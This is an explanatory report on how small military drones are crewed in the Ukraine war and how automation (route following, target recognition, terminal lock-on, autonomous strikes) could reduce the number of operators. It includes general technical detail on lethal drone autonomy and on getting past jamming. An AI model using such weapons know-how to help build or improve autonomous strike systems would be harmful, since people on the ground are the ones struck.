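# Reducing operator workload in small military drones: one operator, many drones, or no one in the loop

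## What does the crew of a small military drone do?

Small military drones are uncrewed aircraft that soldiers launch near the front and control from the ground, over a radio link or a thin cable. A drone usually needs several people on the ground. One flies it, while others find the target, prepare the explosive, keep the radio link working and watch for danger. Armed forces are now automating parts of this work so that one person can run several drones, or a drone can finish its mission with nobody guiding it. Both changes affect how many people a drone needs. Whether a person still decides on each strike is a separate question, though public debate often confuses the two. Most of the evidence comes from Russia's war in Ukraine.

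### The main kinds of drone

A reconnaissance quadcopter has four rotors, can hover, and sends back video. Crews use it to find targets, correct artillery fire and guide other drones. An interviewee in Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, put the range of an unmodified Mavic, a common commercial model, at 3 km. With better antennas and no jamming (blocking the radio or satellite signals a drone needs), it could fly 15 km out and back.

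An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera, usually in goggles. Jajcay, who spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, describes the usual attack version in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). It measures 7 to 12 inches along each side, flies only once, and carries up to 1.5 kg of explosive that goes off when the drone hits its target. The design comes from racing drones, so it is agile and unstable, and it cannot really hover or fly slowly. Some FPVs trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link. Jammers cannot block the cable, but it can snag on trees.

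Heavy bomber drones are larger multirotors that drop their load and return. The Ukrainian Vampire can carry up to 15 kg as far as 40 km. Crews fly it mostly at night because it is easy to see and shoot at. They use it to bomb, lay mines, or bring food and ammunition to cut-off infantry. Interceptors, the newest kind, attack other drones in the air. They cost between $1,000 and $5,000 each, far less than an air-defence missile.

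### One FPV attack, from preparation to impact

The crew first has to reach its position. *Бійці просто не хочуть бачити ворога у себе вдома* (Uriadovyi Kurier) describes a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk that carried its drones and batteries on foot through several kilometres of mud. The crew chose to move in bad weather because enemy drones see less then.

An attack usually begins when a reconnaissance team of two or three people, flying its own drone, spots a target such as a vehicle under some trees. In some Ukrainian units, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the reconnaissance operator passes the location to a duty officer, who authorises the strike and orders a separate FPV crew to carry it out.

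The order reaches that crew through its navigator. RSI Europe, a company that trains FPV teams, treats the navigator as the team's leader and most experienced member. The navigator takes target data from the operations centre and watches the FPV's video on a ground screen, often beside a second feed from the reconnaissance drone. Meanwhile, an explosives engineer mounts and connects the charge. At a fixed position this is often the most dangerous job, since it means leaving cover. The pilot must check the camera, antennas and motors before every flight, according to the recruiting site JoinUArmy. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay worked with had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter.

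Next the crew needs a radio channel. In busy sectors, up to a dozen teams competed for a few frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for one. Some crews also have a relay pilot, who flies a second drone to pass the signal on. Throughout the operation, this pilot repeatedly lands the drone, changes its battery and relaunches it.

The cheap FPV drones Jajcay describes have no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so in flight the pilot finds the way by knowing the terrain and following the navigator's spoken directions, such as "to the right of that tree". According to RSI Europe, the pilot may never see the target directly.

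The last seconds of an attack are the hardest because, close to the ground, hills and buildings cut the drone's link to a pilot who may be 10 km away. The pilot can make the drone climb, point it at the target and let momentum carry it in after the link is lost, but this works poorly against a target as small as a doorway. Terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over this last stretch, is meant to solve this problem.

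In the best conditions, Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from request to strike. The drone hit and blew up the intended target in 43 per cent of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, and in about one sortie in ten the drone hit but the charge failed to explode. These figures come from one team in 2024 and 2025, and Molloy's interviewees say radio links have since moved from analogue to digital video and to signals that hop between frequencies. But Macaulay (2026), in *In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot*, still puts losses among manually flown FPVs at roughly nine in ten where jamming is intense.

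### How many people it takes

A crew also has to protect itself. Watling (2025) reports in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Russian forces systematically locate Ukrainian drone pilots and strike them with artillery, glide bombs and fibre-optic FPVs. Crews therefore hide, place their antennas some distance away because the signals reveal where they come from, and often bring people to provide security.

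Macaulay counts three to six people in an FPV strike team, among them a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a security detail. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article republished in The Straits Times, gives a figure of up to six people to control and maintain even the smallest drone. RSI Europe lists a pilot, a navigator and an explosives engineer, plus a relay pilot if the crew uses a relay drone and a driver if it moves around. None of the three sources counts the reconnaissance team as part of the crew. Adding that team's two or three members to RSI Europe's crew brings the total for one strike to between five and eight people.

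Some crews are smaller. The Irish Times, in *‘Whatever Trump and Putin agree, we’ll fight the invaders’* (2026), visited two soldiers who live in a dugout for about a fortnight at a time and fly FPVs against Russian attack drones from around 7am to 6pm. A Ukrainian Ground Forces vacancy for an *FPV Drone Operator/Technician* combines flying and repairing the drones in one job. But a head count at the launch site can miss people who work elsewhere. One of Molloy's interviewees, who flies interceptors, said that success depends on a radar crew and a main crew working together, and the Unmanned Systems Forces' advertisement for an *FPV Crew Assistant Operator* lists talking to radar duty officers as one of the duties.

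RSI Europe accepts that a team can shrink, but says a smaller team works more slowly and makes more mistakes. It argues that until swarm technology matures, flying six FPVs at once takes six full teams and extra coordination above them. The company sells team training, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the mission described above supports it because several of the jobs have to happen at the same time. Figures in Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* allow a rough check. It reports about 80,000 people in Ukraine's drone programme and 25,000 to 40,000 active combat pilots, which is two to three people per pilot, including the pilot, though the total does not separate crews from other staff.

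Training times are a rough guide to which crew jobs take the most skill. The U.S. Marine Corps, in *Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2025), splits the work among an operator who flies, a payload specialist who arms the drone and a leader who fits attack drones into the unit's plan. The operator needs 20 hours on a simulator and then 200 hours of courses. The payload specialist needs 40 hours and the leader 16, although the leader must already hold the rank of sergeant. In Ukraine, a volunteer told Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (*Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe*, 2025) that two months of training was enough for reconnaissance flights, while an FPV pilot told them that a good FPV pilot needs several months of school and then six weeks to three months in combat.

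### What the work demands of the mind

Cognitive workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A pilot can be fully occupied and still know little about the wider situation, and FPV crews are organised to allow for this. RSI Europe writes that the pilot does not need to maintain situation awareness because other members of the team do.

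Flying the drone mainly strains the pilot's eyes and hands. The goggles fill the field of view with a flat, narrow, often poor picture, and the aircraft needs constant correction. The goggles also prevent the pilot from seeing who is approaching the dugout. The navigator's work strains attention and memory, because it involves matching two video feeds against each other and against the ground, answering a radio, and describing the result quickly enough for the pilot to use. The explosives engineer must work carefully by hand, in the open and under threat. Fatigue reduces everyone's capacity. The two men in the dugout were getting about seven hours' sleep in October, but only three or four in summer, when longer days brought more Russian flights.

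Signal delay makes flying harder because the pilot steers by a picture of where the drone was. At 60 km/h, a drone travels about 1.7 metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds. The pilot has to predict its position and correct the prediction as each new image arrives. Singh (2025), in *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control*, tested nine pilots on a racing simulator with delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds, using a headset to record brain activity. At a medium joystick setting, increasing the delay from 10 to 100 milliseconds raised the stress reading by 13 per cent in novices, 8 per cent in intermediate pilots and 6 per cent in advanced ones. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the study had so few pilots and the paper's text gives larger figures than its tables. Practice seems to make the prediction easier, which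 is consistent with the long training of FPV pilots.

Jamming also adds work. Before take-off, someone has to keep track of which channels are free and when friendly jammers will be on. About 3 per cent of Jajcay's sorties failed because nobody had warned the team about its own side's jamming. If the video breaks up in flight, the pilot must decide within moments whether to climb, press on or give up the drone, relying on memory of the last clear image.

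### Who flies and who decides

Military writers describe a person's role in a strike using the idea of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. A person is *in the loop* if each strike needs their approval. A person *on the loop* can stop a strike, but it doesn't need their approval to go ahead. If people are *out of the loop*, nobody takes part after launch. These terms cover only decisions about force, and don't specify who, if anyone, is flying the drone.

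Even with one drone and a full crew, flying the drone and deciding whether to strike are different jobs. The Cove separates the training to fly a drone from the authority to strike with it, and describes three ways to assign that authority. In the arrangement it recommends, a qualified observer approves the target and the pilot carries out the attack. In a looser arrangement, the pilot receives a location and a target description before launch and needs new approval to attack anything else. In the third, which The Cove rejects, the pilot decides alone based on what the goggles show. All three have a human in the loop, so knowing that a human is in the loop is not enough to tell whether the decision-maker had the rank, training or information to decide well.

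The number of people per drone can therefore change without changing how much authority people hold over each strike, and vice versa. In the Ukrainian duty-officer system, people have full control over each strike, and many of them are needed for a single small aircraft: a reconnaissance team, an FPV crew, and an officer who authorises the strike but never touches the controls.

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, needs far fewer people per drone than the duty-officer system. According to The Straits Times, the drones navigate on their own to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive the instruction to strike targets that the operator has identified. One person can run several aircraft this way and still approve every attack.

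Suppose the drones circle as before, but the software picks the targets, shows each one on the operator's screen and attacks after ten seconds unless the operator presses a stop button. There is still one operator for the same number of drones, but that operator now vetoes strikes instead of approving them. The drone therefore attacks if the operator looks away, which would not happen with Pasika. A broken radio link could also lead to an attack, depending on how the designers programmed the drone to respond.

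When a drone selects its own target after launch, the crew can no longer veto the choice. The Cove reports that in May 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation confirmed the operational use of FPVs of this type, released from a larger carrier drone. People still choose the area and the moment of launch, haul the aircraft forward, arm them and get the carrier into the air. Such a drone might therefore need as many soldiers as an ordinary FPV.

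## Why do armed forces want fewer people per drone?

The most pressing reason is a shortage of soldiers, which is worst in Ukraine. Some of its front-line units are at half strength and cannot rest tired troops often enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026). Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a ground-robot unit, said that Ukraine will never outnumber Russia and has to find its advantage in technology (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, 2026). He aimed to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots in 2026. If each machine still had its own full crew, such a plan might move soldiers from trenches to control posts without greatly reducing the number needed.

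Cutting drone crews does not directly add infantry. Civilians can sign contracts that guarantee them service as drone operators, Kyiv Post reports, so the army cannot simply move spare pilots to the infantry. In *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, Viktoriia Honcharuk of Ukraine's Third Army Corps argued that drones will never replace infantry, because an army needs soldiers on the ground to control it.

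The more direct gain is that the same pilots can fly more missions. A heavy bomber drone may fly for over 25 minutes each way to reach a target 35 to 60 km away, and a mass raid used to need a pilot for every aircraft. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, now uses route-planning software to let one pilot handle up to five bombers, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The pilot connects to each drone for only a few minutes, to line up the strike.

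### Do drones outnumber the people who can fly them?

Drone production is also far easier to increase than the number of pilots, according to the head of the Ukrainian company Ark Robotics, who goes by the pseudonym Achi. As long as each drone needs its own pilot, he says, a bigger fleet needs more operators. His argument appears in Magyar Hírlap's *A háború jövője egyetlen katona kezében lesz* (2025), which retells a Business Insider report. His company is developing software to let one operator control several drones, so he would benefit if armies agreed with him.

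According to Macaulay, Ukraine aims to make about 19,000 FPVs a day in 2026, which would take tens of thousands of specialists, but it trained just over 5,000 drone operators in 2025. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Scaling up the aviation personnel training system in 2025* says that 437 "aviation personnel", a group it does not limit to drone operators, gained the highest certification. Macaulay misreads this as 437 of the 5,000 drone operators. The 5,000 also seems to leave out some people who learned to fly drones. The manufacturer Skyfall told Kyiv Post that its schools alone had trained more than 20,000 operators since 2023, though some were experienced pilots changing to a new aircraft.

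The 19,000 figure also calls for caution, because it may include drones other than FPVs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* reports a plan for 7 million military drones of all types, which is about 19,000 a day. If the figure comes from that plan, the number of FPVs would be lower, although the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year.

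Assume that 19,000 FPVs reach the front every day and that crews launch all of them, once each. The number a crew can launch on a working day depends on weather, targets and free radio channels. At five a day, 3,800 crews must be on duty. If crews spend half their time at the front and half resting or training, the total is 7,600 crews. With three to six people per crew, as Macaulay counts, that is between 22,800 and 45,600 people, not including reconnaissance teams.

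| FPVs launched per crew per day | Crews on duty | Crews including those resting | People, at three per crew | People, at six per crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,500 | 19,000 | 57,000 | 114,000 |
| 5 | 3,800 | 7,600 | 22,800 | 45,600 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 3,800 | 11,400 | 22,800 |

Many of the roughly 80,000 people in Ukraine's drone programme work with reconnaissance drones, bombers and interceptors. The plan still looks feasible with a force of about the present size at five or ten launches a day, but probably not at two. Macaulay's estimate of "tens of thousands" is about right, but it does not by itself show a shortage.

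The growth in drone numbers is a better argument for using fewer people per drone than the total is. Molloy puts Ukrainian consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, or roughly 6,700 a day. If each crew kept launching at the same rate, increasing that to 19,000 a day would take nearly three times as many crews. Finding them would be slow, partly because, as a training adviser told RBC-Ukraine, commanders do not always want to release soldiers for courses longer than a month. But drones have been scarce too. The Euromaidan Press article on the production plan cites an October estimate that a brigade used several hundred FPVs a month and needed about 2,500.

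Training also has to be repeated. In *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Richard Drake argues that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to stay ahead of enemy countermeasures, and that each change means more training. He recommends one-to-many control, in which one operator sets tasks for several drones, supervises them and authorises attacks while software does the routine flying. The commentary calls Drake a guest contributor, and his RUSI biography, *Dr Richard Drake*, says he has been managing director of the defence company Anduril UK since 2023. FlightGlobal reports that the company aims to perfect "one-to-many" autonomy, so Drake is recommending what his company is trying to build, though his point about retraining is still plausible.

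### Lost links and massed attacks

Macaulay thinks jamming may be an even bigger reason for autonomy than crew size. A drone that no longer needs its radio link may still need just as large a crew, but the crew can launch fewer drones per target. Crews often send several at one target, especially at armoured vehicles with extra protection, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher whom Macaulay quotes, estimates that autonomy could reduce the number from eight or nine per target to one or two. If she is right, the same crew could attack at least four times as many targets with the same number of launches.

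The two motives, jamming and a shortage of pilots, can call for different drones. An army worried only about jamming could buy more fibre-optic drones, but one short of pilots would gain little from them because each still needs its own operator.

Massed attacks create a shortage of crews that lasts only minutes. Captain Max Maslii of the Ukrainian Air Force said at the CSIS event that Russia sends more than 5,000 Shaheds a month into Ukraine. Shaheds are long-range attack drones of Iranian design, much larger than an FPV, and Ukrainian crews use small interceptor drones against them. Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov, deputy chief of air defence in the Third Army Corps, said at the same event that Shaheds used to arrive in a line, so one interceptor team could destroy them one by one. Now tens come at once. Some follow a leader with a camera, and another takes over if the leader is shot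 down, which makes them a swarm in the strict sense of a group of drones that coordinate with one another.

An interceptor team has two to four people. If 30 Shaheds pass together and each team has time to attack two, stopping them all takes at least 15 teams within reach of them, and more if any interceptors miss. Most of those teams would have nothing to do an hour later. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, says in Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* that Russia builds 404 Shaheds a day and wants to be able to launch up to 1,000 drones a day. Interceptors that find and chase targets by themselves would let each team engage several at once.

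Vorobiov would not trade 50 systems under human control for 100 under AI, because software that easily spots a Shahed against the sky loses it against a forest. Maslii expects AI to replace people to a large extent, though not the infantry. He expects the next step to be a drone that carries out its whole mission without human input, for example by flying somewhere, landing and waiting for a vehicle or a person to come close. He also says AI will greatly reduce the need for very experienced operators. More people could then do the job, which would help with a pilot shortage even if crews stayed the same size.

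### The Marine fire team

In the United States, the problem is instead that a drone takes people away from a small unit that already has other work to do. DefenseScoop's *‘Cognitive drains’ and weight remain ‘pain points’ for drone employment* (2026) reports that Colonel Jeremie "Hank" Hester, who directs the aviation branch of the Marine Corps' Capabilities Development Directorate, described this problem at a conference in Washington on 2 June 2026.

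Hester said it generally takes two of a Marine fire team's four members to manage an attack drone and a reconnaissance drone, which cuts the team's lethality by 50 per cent. He said the team must also carry 30 pounds (about 14 kg) of ground control stations and accessories, two or three backup drones, and explosives on top of its normal weapons. Carrying all this around the islands of the Pacific or in Eastern Europe would be a "pain", he added. He expects some level of autonomy will be needed to reduce the demands on the team's attention.

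The 50 per cent figure appears to count the Marines who are no longer using their own weapons, rather than measure lost fighting power. It leaves out whatever their drones hit, and Hester said that in the recent Balikatan exercise in the Philippines, drones let squads affect targets farther away than before. If automation let one Marine manage both drones, it would take a quarter of the team off their own weapons instead of half. The weight is harder to reduce, because someone still has to carry the batteries and warhead for a drone that flies itself.

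The US Army has a similar concern. After it held a drone competition for more than 100 soldiers in February 2026, Colonel Hester, who runs its drone programme, said the Army still had no standard packing list for an operator. Some soldiers had packed very little and others far too much. Hester was speaking at an event run for the contractor GDIT, but he is a serving officer describing a problem with equipment his own service is buying, so he is a more disinterested witness than most people who argue for autonomy.

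### Britain, Russia and China

Britain has few drone operators and little money. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher, writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, probably less than half a per cent of the force. He sees software that lets one operator run many drones as a way for these few operators to do more, if the army overcomes its reluctance to buy drones that may soon be obsolete. Matthew Savill, director of military sciences at RUSI, is more guarded in the institute's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026). He calls the emphasis on autonomy and uncrewed systems "a bold bet" that leaves no margin for error if the equipment arrives late. Unlike Ukraine, which is automating an existing drone force, Britain is counting on automation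 before it has built one.

Russia appears to be solving the crew problem by recruiting, which a country with more soldiers can do. Syrskyi, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, says that Russia's drone forces already number 80,000 and that it plans to have 165,500 in 2026 and almost 210,000 by 2030 (Ukrinform, *Syrskyi*). RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports a lower planned figure from him, 101,000, which would still be an increase. Russia may be automating as well, but nothing in these plans suggests that it aims to save manpower.

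China's motives are the hardest to establish. Western writers often imagine large numbers of Chinese drones in an invasion of Taiwan, and Tollast points out that some of these visions come from light shows, in which every movement is programmed in advance. Light shows prove that one control station can put many aircraft in the air, but we cannot infer from them whether or why the Chinese armed forces want smaller crews.

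These differences matter for the argument that armed forces must automate because their rivals will. If one side can put more drones in the air per soldier, the argument goes, the other has to match it or be overwhelmed, even if both would prefer a slower pace. Drake ends his commentary with a version of this argument, urging Western countries to change how they buy drones and train people "before our adversaries". Maslii describes the coming contest over autonomy as a game with two players using the same tools.

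Part of this is well supported. Syrskyi says in Kyiv Post (2026) that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026, or about 20,000 a day. The Ukrainian General Staff's daily reports put Russian use far lower, at around 6,000 a day early in the year, according to Antena 3's *Pe lângă acest militar, Putin mai vrea alți 164.999*, but Ukraine needs an answer even to that many. However, a rival's large number of drones is a reason to use fewer people per drone only if a country cannot find enough crews. It could also justify better air defence or more pilots. Countries also risk racing against something that does not yet exist. The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow’s autonomy* (2026) warns Australian planners against believing that fully autonomous swarms have already arrived or are one purchase away.

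### Does automation save labour or move it?

Having fewer people at the controls does not always reduce the total number of people needed. According to Euromaidan Press, Yevhen Lesin of the 412th Nemesis brigade, a Ukrainian drone unit, told the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people. He favours some automation, including interceptors that need no guidance after launch, but objects to autonomy for its own sake.

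Some of the work is maintenance. According to RBC-Ukraine's article on training, soldiers have to clean and repair a ground robot and replace damaged parts after each mission, so the front increasingly needs people who understand both mechanics and electronics. US Marine bomb-disposal technicians told DefenseScoop that remotely operated vehicles keep them away from explosives in the water, but that learning to use the machines, maintaining them and analysing their data add to an already heavy workload.

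Much of the labour in drone operations is done by people other than pilots. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, lists 15 linked functions that support his pilots, including surveillance, jamming and making explosives, according to DroneXL (2026). Having one pilot fly five bombers saves four pilots, but somebody still has to arm all five aircraft, charge their batteries and plan their routes.

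Other work moves to the manufacturers, where skilled people are also scarce. The drone maker BlueBird Tech lacks engineers and so sometimes cannot adapt its products as fast as soldiers need, according to iDNES.cz's *Ukrajinské zbrojovky brzdí nedostatek odborníků. Firmy hledají i mezi důchodci*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting. AI adds to this work. Honcharuk said that tactics change roughly every four months, and that developers must then retrain the models while soldiers die waiting.

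This weakens the case for automation more for some kinds of work than for others. A team of engineers can write one update and install it on thousands of drones, so the labour per drone falls as the fleet grows. Repair work grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, because a technician repairs them one at a time. Software that replaces piloting therefore saves the most labour on expendable drones, which nobody has to maintain after a mission, and the least on complicated machines that come back damaged.

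Some people would rather spend the money on pilots. An opinion article in the Washington Times (2026) argues that skilled pilots with simple drones will always beat poorly trained ones with smart drones. Its author's company, Vector, supplies trained operators, so this side of the debate also has a commercial interest. Better evidence comes from Brovdi, who wants every strike crew to reach ten confirmed kills a month. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone commander proposes “Standard-10” for every strike crew in country* (2026) reports a tenfold gap between the average crew and the best. Some of that gap must come from differences in terrain, equipment and the supply of targets. But if skill explains even part of it, training could improve the results of Ukraine's existing crews without any new autonomy.

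## Which of the pilot's tasks can software take over?

Software is already good at keeping an FPV drone level and steering it into a target that a person has pointed out. It is much worse at finding and identifying targets.

### Keeping the drone steady

A quadcopter stays level only if something constantly adjusts the speed of its four rotors. On reconnaissance drones such as the Mavic, software normally does this, and the aircraft hovers if the pilot lets go of the controls. On cheap FPV attack drones, the pilot still controls tilt, rotation and power by hand with little room for error, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The March 2025 study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

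Some attack drones now have a form of cruise control. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9, which has this feature, is one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. If jamming disrupts the link, the pilot can switch on cruise control, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. The pilot then takes over again. But the drone can't determine its position, so if the wind pushes it sideways, it can come out some way from where the pilot expected.

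### Navigation and transit

A drone can navigate without satellite signals by using its camera. One method compares the ground below with stored satellite images or terrain data. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already using this method in the 1980s (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*). Another method, visual odometry, estimates how far the drone has moved by measuring how features on the ground shift from one image to the next. Small errors add up because each estimate starts from the one before. Matching the view to a map can correct them if the map is up to date and the ground has enough features to match.

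Skydio, an American company whose reconnaissance drones Ukraine uses, could at first rely on visual odometry only below 30 metres, because the camera picked out too few features from higher up. The company told CSIS that it has since raised the limit to 300 metres. Fog, snow and darkness still degrade images from ordinary cameras.

Once a drone can determine its position, flying a planned route is fairly easy to automate. Sine Engineering sells modules that let a Mavic fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and come back, while the pilot only turns the camera. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says in Euromaidan Press that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. The bombers of Lasar's Group also fly most of their route without a pilot. Automating the route is less useful for an FPV attack a few kilometres away, since the journey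 is short and the cheapest drones lack the necessary sensors.

People still have to plan the route, which can be a lot of work. Ukraine's long-range attack drones, which are much larger than FPVs, often follow more than 1,000 waypoints to get around Russian air defences. CSIS describes an operator of one of these drones, the Lyutyi, who receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages, written by people he does not know. Software flies parts of the Lyutyi's route and a person mostly flies the final approach, which is the reverse of how most software-assisted FPVs work.

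An error also has more time to cause harm on a long flight. An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a system error during a 200 km autonomous flight could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians. He expects that operators will keep bringing weapons to the target area before the software starts to search.

### Searching for a target

Searching involves deciding where to look and noticing what is there, and software mostly helps with the noticing. Ukraine's military video system, VEZHA, ranks live drone feeds by how much is happening in them, so that analysts watch a battle before an empty field. When CSIS described the system, people still did most of the classifying and logging. For recorded footage, the team used the software only for blurry or high-altitude video, because video from a low-flying Mavic is clear enough for people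 and analysing it by computer is expensive.

Software can help interceptor pilots find a target and steer to it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that scans the sky and marks a Shahed on the pilot's screen. The company says the module detects a Shahed at twice the range of the human eye. RBC-Ukraine reports that after the pilot locks on to the Shahed, the interceptor can steer itself the rest of the way.

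The Hornet, an attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines, does more of the search for targets. According to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet* (2026), it costs about €5,000, has a range of about 100 km and carries a 5 kg warhead. Its software marks possible targets in green on the operator's screen. When the operator chooses one to attack, its marking turns red and the drone flies into the target.

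In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto the targets they find. The two accounts disagree about range and, more importantly, leave it unclear whether an operator always makes the final choice. Crews may use the drone both ways, depending on whether the video link holds.

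### Recognising a target

Automatic target recognition software detects an object, classifies it, for example as a tank or a van, and then tracks it. To classify the object, it compares the camera image with patterns it learned from labelled images. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst who spoke to UNN, stresses that the software doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

The accuracy of recognition software depends heavily on the images used to train it. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, tests such software on images that were not used to train it, which show the same tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind an anti-drone net. The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys, so developers have to keep retraining the software.

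CSIS reports that target recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. The range is probably shorter on cheap drones. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report by Stepanenko (2025) for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer as saying that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The CSIS study is inconsistent about decoys. In the summary, CSIS credits AI with countering decoys that deceive the human eye, but it later lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse both software and people.

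In most Ukrainian systems, recognition software only suggests targets to the operator, who checks them and chooses what to attack. If the software misses something, the operator may still spot it, and if it marks a wreck or a farm vehicle, the operator can ignore it. These safeguards disappear if the drone attacks whatever the software recognises. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, still describes the technology as imperfect and prone to many errors in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), published in December.

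### The final approach

Following a target that someone has already picked is much easier than recognising one. The software has to find the patch of each new image that most resembles the patch it was following a fraction of a second earlier. Little changes in that time, and the software does not need to identify the object, so it follows a tank, a tractor or a burnt-out car in the same way. Recognition has no previous image to rely on. The software must match a new object to a general category, from any angle and in any season.

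A following error usually makes the drone miss or hit something near the target, while a recognition error can send it accurately into the wrong object. As an example of a following error, Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

Terminal guidance needs only the easier task, as long as a person picks the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of The Fourth Law's Lupynis drone. A pilot flew it by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The monitor flashed red when the drone locked on, and the pilot let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The software is meant to take over for the last 500 metres, with one algorithm following the target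 and another flying the aircraft.

This reduces the skill a pilot needs because manual flying is hardest in the last stretch. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for FPVs, far longer than those in Singh's simulator experiment. In that time, a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. A computer on the drone works from the current image, so it can correct the course at once, and fatigue and fear don't affect it.

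Terminal guidance survives jamming for the same reason. The images and steering commands no longer have to travel over a radio link, so a jammer has nothing to interrupt. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who locks on from 500 metres has finished steering before the drone enters that zone. The drone also keeps steering itself when it drops behind a hill and loses the signal, whereas Jajcay's had to rely on momentum.

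But terminal guidance cannot help a drone that never gets close enough to lock on. According to Stepanenko, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line rather than near targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones after launch. Cruise control or better radios may get some drones through, and a fibre-optic cable avoids the problem altogether.

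The VGI-9 can hit a vehicle moving at up to 80 km/h, but it can't reliably hit the weakest part of a tank. The pilot can correct the aim or call off the attack only if the link is still working.

### Return and damage assessment

Most attack FPVs never come back, so automatic return matters mainly for bombers and reconnaissance drones. Sine's modules already bring a Mavic home. In March 2025, The Fourth Law was testing software that would drop a bomb at the right moment and then hand the drone back to the pilot for the return flight. The company also planned to automate take-off and landing so that a pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

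After the attack, someone has to find out what it achieved. The Hornet sends clear video through Starlink, a satellite internet service, almost until it hits, so its operator can judge the result. A drone that attacks under jamming may send nothing, and its crew then has to send a second drone to look at the target or guess. Software can help analysts sort through the footage, but when CSIS described the VEZHA system, people using it still recorded most destroyed vehicles themselves. Automating the final approach can therefore make damage assessment harder, because the drone can attack without the video link that used to show the result.

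### How much better are assisted drones?

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Like Bondar, it reports that the number of drones needed per target falls from eight or nine to one or two. It also says that crews can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. These figures rest on interviews with officials and manufacturers, many of whom have reason to favour the technology. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) repeated them a year later.

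The number of drones needed per target can be calculated from the success rate, so the agreement between the two figures doesn't confirm either one. A crew needs on average about eight drones for each success if 12 per cent of them succeed, and between one and two if 75 per cent do.

The improvement also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that small FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Reaching 75 per cent would make a typical pilot at least five times as successful and a highly skilled one about twice as successful. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law told Euromaidan Press that adding automatic lock-on to a cheap radio-controlled drone makes it two to four times more effective, a smaller gain than CSIS's headline figures imply.

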